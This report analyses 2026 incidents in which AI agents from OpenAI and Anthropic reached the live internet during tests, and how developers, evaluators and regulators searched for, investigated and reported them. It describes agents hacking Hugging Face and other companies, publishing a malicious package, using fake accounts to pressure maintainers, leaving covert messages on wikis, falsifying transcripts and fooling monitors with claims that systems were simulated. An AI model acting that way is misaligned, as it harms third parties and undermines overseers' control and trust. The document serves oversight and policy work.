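OpenAI's report similarly says there is no evidence that the July incident is connected to activity on 26 May, when agents in a separate research job found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and then a relay to the internet. This depends on what "connected" means. OpenAI may well be right that no credential or file links the two events. But it also writes that the July agents' model had trained during the period when agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and that training had rewarded some out-of-bounds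 probing. The two events may therefore share a cause even if neither led to the other. OpenAI also said it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but the weight of that finding again depends on what it had searched.

### How many sources stand behind a claim

*Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Hugging Face's notice in SecurityBrief UK on 20 July, and IT Brief Australia ran the same article the next day. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also drew on the notice. Everything the three articles say about the attack came from the company's statement, so they do not independently confirm the intrusion. They are better evidence of what the notice said when they were published, because if Hugging Face later changed it without saying so, the new text would no longer match them.

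OpenAI's attribution on 21 July added a second source for only some of the claims. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) took the identity of the models from OpenAI and the course of the intrusion from Hugging Face. It also repeated Hugging Face's figure of "tens of thousands" of actions alongside the more than 17,000 events Hugging Face had recorded. In an early post, Willison listed the three documents then available. Because one of them, the academic paper on ExploitGym, was published two months before the attack, only the two company statements were evidence of what had happened.

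The claim that Modal's platform was not compromised spread in the same way. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, made it in a statement to Reuters, quoted by Willison, which also said that a customer had published an open endpoint. Hugging Face and OpenAI later repeated Modal's assurance, so all these reports rely on Modal, which has an obvious interest in saying its platform was secure. OpenAI adds some support of its own, since it describes agents that gained control inside the customer's container and does not report that they got any further into Modal.

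The four accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and JFrog, which makes the package server's software, agree partly because they share material. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, METR took the technical details of the intrusion from both companies, and OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerabilities. The accounts are therefore not fully independent, though breached.company counted them as such by the end of August.

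Counting the records behind the accounts is safer than counting the accounts themselves. OpenAI holds the transcripts and the contents of its package server, while Hugging Face holds its platform logs. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on a further source, more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. Those files cover only what the agents chose to put there, but outsiders can study them without relying on OpenAI or Hugging Face to select the evidence.

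By this count, the central claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is strongly supported, because records kept by two companies with different interests show it. The only evidence for the 27 June alert is OpenAI's own records.

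## How can a developer tell whether it has found every incident?

OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders can't check the search behind that statement. They can partly check a search by Anthropic, which in 2026 reported three incidents from its own tests and then found a fourth that the search had missed.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI had identified its own models as the attackers, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching for incidents. It had found three by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed them on 30 July, after the company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search so many transcripts quickly.

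In August, staff assembling transcripts for a planned review by METR noticed a set of runs with internet access that the agents had missed. Those runs contained the fourth incident, which occurred in January, about three months before the earliest incident in the July report. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude had to find a flag and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

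- Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at the fictional target company would install a certain software package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude used to open the company's database.
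- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one it downloaded user records in bulk and deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets, decided that neighbouring machines belonged to the exercise, and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
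- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine, where it read one person's private information, and continued until it had used up its token budget.

Anthropic reports no record tampering in any of these cases and says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The Mythos 5 case comes closest to concealment, because a malicious package with the name a user expects misleads whoever installs it. Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on other models, which graded much of the material, and its staff could not check all of the models' output by hand.

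### What three out of four can show

Recall is the share of real incidents that a search finds:

recall = incidents found ÷ (incidents found + incidents missed).

Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known, so its recall is at most 75%. Any undiscovered incidents would make it lower. If there is one, recall is 60%, and if there are three, it is 43%.

Four cases are far too few for a firm estimate. The Wilson formula, applied earlier to METR's message tracing, gives an interval of 30 to 95%. That range assumes the four cases are a random sample of all incidents, but they all come from one company's exercises, and two of the models reached the internet by the same route. Counting runs instead of incidents raises the share that the July search found to 86%, or six of the seven known runs, because Opus 4.7's four runs count as one incident.

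Concealment raises the estimate, because hidden incidents are the least likely to appear on any list of known cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents took place and the agents hid half of them. Two independent searches, A and B, each find 20% of the hidden incidents and 80% of the others.

| | Open | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took place | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
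| Found by B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |

Search A found 50 of the 100 incidents, so its recall was 50%. A developer who knew only about the 66 incidents that searches A and B found between them would calculate A's recall as 76%. A better estimate is the share of B's finds that A also found, which is 34 out of 50, or 68%. This is still too high because both searches tend to find the same easy cases. The agent had hidden its actions in 32 of the 34 incidents that neither search found.

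A search can miss an incident because nobody included the transcript or because the reader didn't recognise what was in it. Recall, the share of all incidents that the search finds, is therefore the share whose transcripts are included multiplied by the share of those that the search flags. If both are 90%, recall is 81%. Anthropic's description suggests that its agents overlooked a whole set of runs. If so, reading the other transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

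### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

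Finding the four known cases again is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the search because its designers already knew what those cases looked like. The initial scan might also have missed an agent that had disguised the addresses in its record, in which case Claude would never have read its transcript.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not cover less serious cases. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed several such cases, which it had discovered in late September. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July, and Anthropic did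 not find out for 72 days. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four, so they don't contradict its September statement.

An agent's reasoning can also sway the model that reads it, as METR found with Sol. Mythos 5 kept writing that the systems it encountered were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. In July, Anthropic had accepted the model's stated belief as the explanation for the attacks. It now calls the reasoning biased and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

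One of Anthropic's monitoring models made the same mistake. Anthropic gave it the first three incidents to see whether it would have caught them. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because it took the talk of a simulation in Mythos 5's chain of thought to mean that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. But it flagged the internal research model's transcript only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. It did not flag the tool calls and results alone. Searching transcripts only with the chain of thought, or only without it, would therefore have missed one of these two cases.

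A developer can also miss incidents by searching for too narrow a kind of behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's own sandbox tools to reach outside resources. That finding could be true and still not cover the four incidents, in which Claude used an open connection in another company's environment.

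### The alarm at AISI

AISI discovered its incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run of the test and isolated the machines.

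They then used automated scans and expert reading to review all 122 runs, which involved seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by the Mythos 5 agent that vouched for its own code through fake accounts. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then used the fake accounts to press one of them for approval. After a public challenge, it considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

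One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. Because the runs influenced one another, nine out of 43 can't serve as a general rate of misconduct for Mythos 5.

The agent set off the alarm by using Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project. Its false identities played no part. If the agent had told the same lies over an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of them only from the maintainer. AISI concedes that the alert came from general security monitoring, not a system built to watch the test, and it is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

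A search of Anthropic's records would probably not have found the transcripts, because they were in AISI's research environment, even though Anthropic had built the model responsible for most of the actions. So evaluators need to run their own searches. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

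A developer can also look at companies that build tests for several developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, and mentions the publication's summer report of three breaches at three labs that shared a vendor. A fault in a vendor's environment can affect every developer that uses it, so if one developer has an incident, each of the others has reason to search.

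### Websites that outsiders found

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx's research group reported that OpenAI agents had turned a German-language wiki into a message board. Five days later, Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described six outside investigations that had found similar messages on more than ten other sites. The researchers think the agents had to answer difficult questions and were allowed to read the web but not post to it. The agents found ways to leave notes on old wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners run by two universities.

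Many of the investigators took strings of data from the German wiki and found identical ones elsewhere from around the same time. They also matched usernames and looked for the same obscure research questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some traced messages to addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. An Azure address alone is weak evidence, since many other companies rent machines there, but it is much stronger together with a matching string.

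Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff counted at least ten. Nolan (2026) reports at least 12 in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*. Reuters could not verify every site. The counts should not be added together, because most of the investigators found the same core group of sites.

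The overlap between Yoon's list and Von Arx's could still help estimate the total number of sites. If 12 sites were on both lists (an invented number), the method applied to searches A and B would give an estimate of 18 × 23 ÷ 12, or about 35. The true total would probably be higher, because investigators who start from the same strings tend to find the same sites.

Reuters reports that OpenAI kept the activity quiet for months and did not explain why. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the recall of OpenAI's review. If OpenAI's public statements don't mention a site, the review may have missed it, or OpenAI may have known about it and not disclosed it.

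In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company said that its review was continuing and that it was prioritising cases by type and severity of impact on third parties. It was also examining milder abuse, such as spam. Reviewing the most severe cases first makes sense for limiting harm, but it can leave early warnings until last. The message board on OpenAI's package server would have looked like a minor problem in May, but in July agents used it to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

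Site owners could help fill the gaps, since their server logs may record when a message arrived and from where. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. A later version of the story, Satter and Seetharaman's *Selon des chercheurs, les agents rebelles d'OpenAI auraient utilisé au moins dix*, adds that OpenAI is contacting owners.

Outside researchers kept finding traces of agent incidents. In October, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that the research lab Transluce had found a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents thought to be OpenAI's. OpenAI had itself disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on the sites of two other federal agencies.

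### How each route performed

| Route | Example | Time from event to discovery | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alarm | AISI's Tor alert | Up to three days | Actions that look like normal traffic |
| Affected party | Hugging Face's response to the July break-in | About two days | Intrusions into organisations with little monitoring |
| Developer's own search | Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months | Runs outside the search; persuasive reasoning |
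| Work for an outside evaluator | Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | Records that nobody collects for the evaluator |
| Outside researchers | The German wiki | One to four months, up to publication | Anything without a public trace |
| Press | Reuters' comparison of six investigations | As above | Cases that no source brings forward |

Affected parties are a less reliable source than the Hugging Face case suggests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July report had not noticed the intrusions. The Philadelphia police department's spam filter kept the false tip from investigators but didn't identify the sender as an AI agent.

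For weeks or months, the wiki messages were on the open web, where anyone could search for them. Anthropic's fourth incident left no known public trace, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding it without the transcripts. A developer that only searches the web or only reviews transcripts will therefore miss cases that the other method would find easily.

### Designing a search

A developer can't prove that it has found every incident, but it can measure how well its search works on known material and publish the limits. The cases above suggest five steps.

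1. Include runs according to what the agent could have reached, whatever its instructions or the test's design said. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in runs that were supposed to have no internet access. The developer should list every archive first, including those held by vendors and evaluators, and add any run with a public address in its transcript or network log.

2. Use several methods that are likely to fail in different ways. A model can read each transcript once with the chain of thought and once without it. A separate program can compare the transcript with network logs that the agent could not alter. Investigators can also work backwards from outside traces, as the researchers did with the German wiki. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent found accounts on the victim's system that other AI agents had probably created, and such accounts can lead investigators to further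 runs.

3. Plant test cases in the archives before the search begins, without telling the people who run it. If the search finds 27 out of 30, its recall on such cases is 90%, with an interval of 74 to 97%. The cases must go in before anyone selects transcripts, since otherwise they test only the reading. Some should contain concealment, such as a false tool result or an omitted failure. Anthropic already has a source of material, because Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of its runs in a simulated hacking exercise. But such transcripts may contain signs that they are simulated, and a search that finds them easily may do worse on real ones.

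4. Have people read samples, including transcripts that the search rejected. A purely random sample would be of little use here because incidents are so rare. If people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's initial scan set aside, and found nothing, up to one in a thousand could still contain an incident. That would be 472,000 transcripts. Reviewers should spend most of their time where incidents are more likely, such as long runs, impossible tasks and gaps in the record, and keep a smaller random sample for surprises.

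5. Publish what the search left out. Anthropic lists the main groups of transcripts it included, but "many non-cyber evaluations" doesn't tell readers which ones it excluded. A useful statement would give the dates and archives searched, the lowest severity counted, the results on planted cases, and the number of transcripts that people read. It would also name the records nobody could search, such as those a vendor still holds or a developer has already deleted.

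## How independent must an investigation be?

A developer may publish the limits of its own search, but it also chose them. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to conduct an outside review of the attack on Hugging Face, but they worked in OpenAI's offices, used records it supplied, and followed terms it had helped to write.

### What the two sides agreed

Under an agreement of 29 July, the investigators could address seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. These six resembled a general plan METR had just published. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's plan was for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious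 in depth. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The agreement left out three subjects from METR's plan: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

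OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents first gained administrator access to its package server on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Checking the 26 June claim was outside the scope of METR's investigation. Nearly all the records METR saw date from 7 July or later. METR received one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July, and had only OpenAI's assurance that METR had missed no critical step between late June and the rebuild.

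The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could ask for more data. They also depended on OpenAI's tools. Filters against hacking content interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in usage credits, and its standing policy covers both choices.

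METR's investigators lost access when they left the building, and they wrote much of the report afterwards. In one episode, an agent promised to risk its own task for the others, tried to delay, and then seemed to give in under pressure. METR could not confirm from its notes that the agent went through with it.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could outline the terms, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase any others they wanted to use. OpenAI also sent four rounds of comments between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

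A notice on the first page states that, except where the text indicates otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because it lets the investigators reveal a serious dispute even if they can't reveal its subject. However, it doesn't let readers check the reasoning. METR calculated that resets had wiped 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. METR thought this overstated the lost activity and published an estimate of 3 to 4%, which may well be right, but OpenAI had METR's reasons for lowering the figure removed.

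### The case against these terms

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that the investigators did not examine how agents later took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, he called this takeover the most alarming event of the episode, ahead of the attack on Hugging Face, partly because no outsider had published an assessment of it.

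This gap weakens METR's findings on concealment. METR saw no agent succeed in editing earlier entries in its transcript by 13 July. But it warns that the agents' later access to OpenAI's systems could have given them new ways to do so, and it had no transcripts from the agents with that access. The 13 July end date therefore excluded the period when agents were most likely to succeed in tampering.

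Two writers from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena, object to the arrangement itself. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams, they wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". This is slightly too broad, since Hugging Face examined its own systems and outsiders studied files the agents had left in public, but it is accurate for OpenAI's transcripts and servers, where most of the evidence was. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. It would have its own staff and money, and could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR.

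Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* similarly complains that developers across the industry largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what outsiders learn. Some critics go further and deny that the METR report was independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and could choose not to invite the investigators next time.

That last charge is too strong, because the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts and the number of agents that joined the attack. But the terms protected OpenAI on the matters that could have damaged it most. Outsiders could not judge whether its safeguards were adequate or why its staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. The seventh question did lead to a useful finding, that the benchmark's many impossible tasks pushed agents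 towards cheating. However, the agreement let investigators examine a benchmark that others had built but not OpenAI's training.

### The investigators' reply

The investigators defend the arrangement mainly on practical grounds. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, its researchers answered their questions during a busy period, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR thinks this set an "excellent precedent" for similar outside investigations.

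The exchanges over missing data support part of this defence. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of records but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full set would take substantial time to assemble. After the investigators' draft of 7 August warned that the existing transcripts probably missed most of the attack, OpenAI invited them back to examine a more complete set. The prospect of a published report describing such a large gap probably influenced OpenAI, although it may have needed the extra days to collect the records anyway. An investigator with no legal powers can put pressure on a company by stating exactly what it has withheld, provided the company can't delete the statement.

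METR also admits in a footnote that concern about how companies would react affected judgement calls its investigators made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and it did not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents voluntarily. The investigators also knew that their report might make companies less willing to bring in outsiders. They stand by their substantive claims about the questions in scope.

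The admission makes the report more credible on the whole, since the investigators had little to gain by including it. But the footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't tell whether the investigators only softened some adjectives, which would matter little, or left out a finding because it seemed marginal and would have annoyed OpenAI. The investigators could have reduced this problem by giving the unedited draft to a third party, who could publish it or describe the changes if a dispute arose.

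The worry behind the admission is reasonable while access is voluntary, because a company that expects harsh treatment can withhold its records. It is also a reason to make access compulsory, since no developer would then be put at a disadvantage by being more open than its competitors. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". She was talking about minimum standards to stop models being motivated to cheat, but the argument applies equally to investigations.

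### Five decisions

Different people may control different parts of an investigation, and calling the whole investigation "independent" or "not independent" hides this. The table therefore scores five decisions separately. A score of 0 means that the company under investigation decides, 1 that the company and the investigators share control, and 2 that the investigators decide within limits set by law. The scores are judgements based on the published terms and the NTSB's rules.

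| Decision | METR and Redwood | A developer's internal review | Statutory accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | 1: OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | 0: the company | 2: the investigating body |
| Who selects the data? | 1: OpenAI supplied it, in the end by a simple rule METR could test | 0: the company | 2: the investigators, who can compel its release |
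| Who pays? | 1: no fee, but about $400,000 in credits | 0: the company | 2: the public |
| Who may redact? | 0: OpenAI, though METR could flag important removals | 0: the company | 2: the investigating body, within laws on trade secrets and recordings |
| Who decides on publication? | 1: METR published, after four rounds of comments | 0: the company | 2: the investigating body |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because the decisions are not equally important. Control over scope and data matters more than who pays. A generous fee might influence an investigator's tone, but an investigator who never receives the transcripts from 19 July can say very little about what agents did that day.

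A company can also score 0 throughout and still know more than any outsider. OpenAI's review had external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). According to a slide from OpenAI's conference talk, recorded by the blogger Arent, the review covered more than seven billion agent runs and used three million hours of processor time. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. But three million hours across seven billion runs is only about a second and a half per run, so most runs can have received only a quick scan.

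An internal review is weaker when its staff want to pursue something their managers would rather leave alone. Willison quotes a Reuters report that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, including the messages on the German wiki. The company's first view of an incident can also narrow its search. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially treated the attack mainly as a security problem and only later understood that it resulted from models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security team looks first for the vulnerability that was exploited, and may not think to ask for the training records.

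### How air accident investigation works

When a civil aircraft crashes in the United States, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and related records until the NTSB takes custody. The board can issue subpoenas, inspect premises and test parts. Its own laboratory reads the flight recorders, so the airline doesn't choose which parts of the recordings investigators see.

The manufacturer still takes part, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The NTSB can name the manufacturer, the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union as parties to an investigation. Each sends technical staff to work under an NTSB investigator, and none may send a lawyer or an insurer. Parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

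The NTSB also decides who stays involved in an investigation. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public details about the investigation into a panel that had blown off one of its 737s in flight. The board responded by cutting off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. In August, by contrast, OpenAI could have ended the investigators' access at any time.

Aviation accident investigators do not decide who is legally at fault. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an investigation, and US law keeps the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit the investigators' factual findings. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, regulates airlines and manufacturers and can punish violations. The separation is meant to encourage engineers and pilots to speak openly. It also spares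 the NTSB from defending rules it wrote itself, but it means the board can only recommend changes.

Independent investigations take time. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, but its final report often takes a year or more. METR and Redwood published their findings four weeks after agreeing on their terms.

### What carries over to AI

The duty to preserve evidence carries over most easily. It would have to cover transcripts, logs held outside the agent's reach, and the model itself. According to notes relayed by the blogger Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated. A deactivated model can still exist in storage, and a legal order could prevent its deletion. Investigators might then rerun it on an isolated system and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with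 a crashed aircraft and its crew.

The party system would also suit AI incidents if victims could be parties, which air accident boards do not normally allow. Hugging Face was a victim, and it also held logs that helped to check OpenAI's account. An AI investigation should let the affected organisation help to establish the facts, and should include any outside company that built the test. Developers would supply engineers to explain their systems but could not edit the analysis.

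Other features of air accident investigation are harder to copy:

- A crash is hard to miss, while an AI agent's actions may go unnoticed for months. A board that waits for someone to report an accident would miss many of the cases that matter most, so it would need either a duty on developers to report or the power to open searches itself.
- Regulators specify what a flight recorder must capture and how much heat and force it must survive. Developers largely choose what their transcripts contain and whether a second record exists to check them against.
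- Handing a model that can break into companies to more people is dangerous in itself. A board would need secure computers and strict limits on who could use the model.
- Reading the July transcripts took a great deal of computing power and the help of a model that had joined the attack. A public board would have to pay for its own computing, and would need access to models from more than one developer.
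- Separating safety from blame is more difficult when the event looks like a crime. If the US attorney general concludes that an air accident may have been an intentional criminal act, the FBI takes the lead. Agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately in a functional sense, but apparently no person meant them to, so a rule based on human intent gives no clear answer about who should lead.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than the July redactions suggest. Aircraft manufacturers have them too, and the NTSB examines their parts and documents but leaves some commercial details out of what it publishes. An AI board could check an estimate against the full data and report whether the data supported it, even if the method had to stay secret. Importantly, the board rather than the developer would decide what had to stay secret, after hearing the developer's objections.

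### A board without a subpoena

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, is in some ways a closer precedent. It brought together government officials and private security experts to study major computer intrusions. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate, much as METR did.

The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined an intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service by hackers linked to China. Microsoft cooperated, but the board still concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft of a crucial key. Microsoft told the board two months later that the explanation was inaccurate, but took another four months to correct it publicly, and did so only after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

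This case weakens the argument that voluntary cooperation requires a gentle report. Microsoft had strong reasons to help, because the US government was both a customer and one of the victims. A nonprofit that needs an invitation has far less influence, but a company might accept harsh findings from a body it can't easily ignore.

The board had conflicts of interest because some of its private members worked for companies that competed with Microsoft. It also depended on the government. Its inquiry into Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks stopped in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. The NTSB is better protected because Congress established it by law and its members serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed its vice-chair in May 2025. An AI board would need protection from political pressure as well as from developers.

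### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. The same month, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

An embedded evaluator could solve some of the problems METR had in July. Someone already on site can see the first alert, copy the message board before it changes, and follow up a doubtful anecdote without waiting for another invitation. Of the five decisions in the table, this arrangement could most improve the choice of data. It wouldn't by itself change who may redact or publish, and an evaluator who works beside the same staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. The contract should therefore let evaluators choose their own questions, keep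 independent copies of records, and state publicly when the company has refused access.

Anthropic had already taken a step in this direction. By early September it was bringing in METR researchers to help explain its incidents, according to CBS News. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic had found an incident that its earlier search missed. An invited review of past incidents is still narrower than giving outside investigators a permanent place inside the company.

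On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who checks whether a company's controls work may discover an incident, but doesn't automatically have the power to investigate it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". That may be the oversight he promised, but an official in charge of a voluntary accord would still need a separate legal power to make a developer hand over a transcript.

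## What must be reported, to whom and how soon?

Whether or not they sign an accord, developers must already report certain incidents to the authorities in California and the EU, and New York will require this from January 2027. In California and New York, the duty can arise because a model deceived its developer in a dangerous way, while in the EU it depends mainly on harm. An incident in which an agent falsifies its records during a test might therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU, while an open attack on a company by an agent might be reportable only in the EU.

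### The rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act defines a reportable incident the same way as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026) but sets a shorter deadline (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

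The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies can comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's reporting rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, add fixed deadlines that Article 55 lacks.

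| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": one of three kinds of serious harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reports exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Yes |
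| New York, RAISE Act | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours as in California | Reports exempt; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to tell the public | Yes |
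| EU code of practice | Listed harms, including a serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish incident reports | Yes, for companies that signed |
| EU, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority where it occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to tell the public | Formally yes, but its reach is disputable |

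Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The status of Article 73 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists its reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, postponed other rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. One large group of the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

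A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until then. A regulator could answer that lawmakers postponed those sections but not Article 73. The regulator's reading fits the text better, but the duty would be hard to enforce while it depends on a category that is not yet in legal effect.

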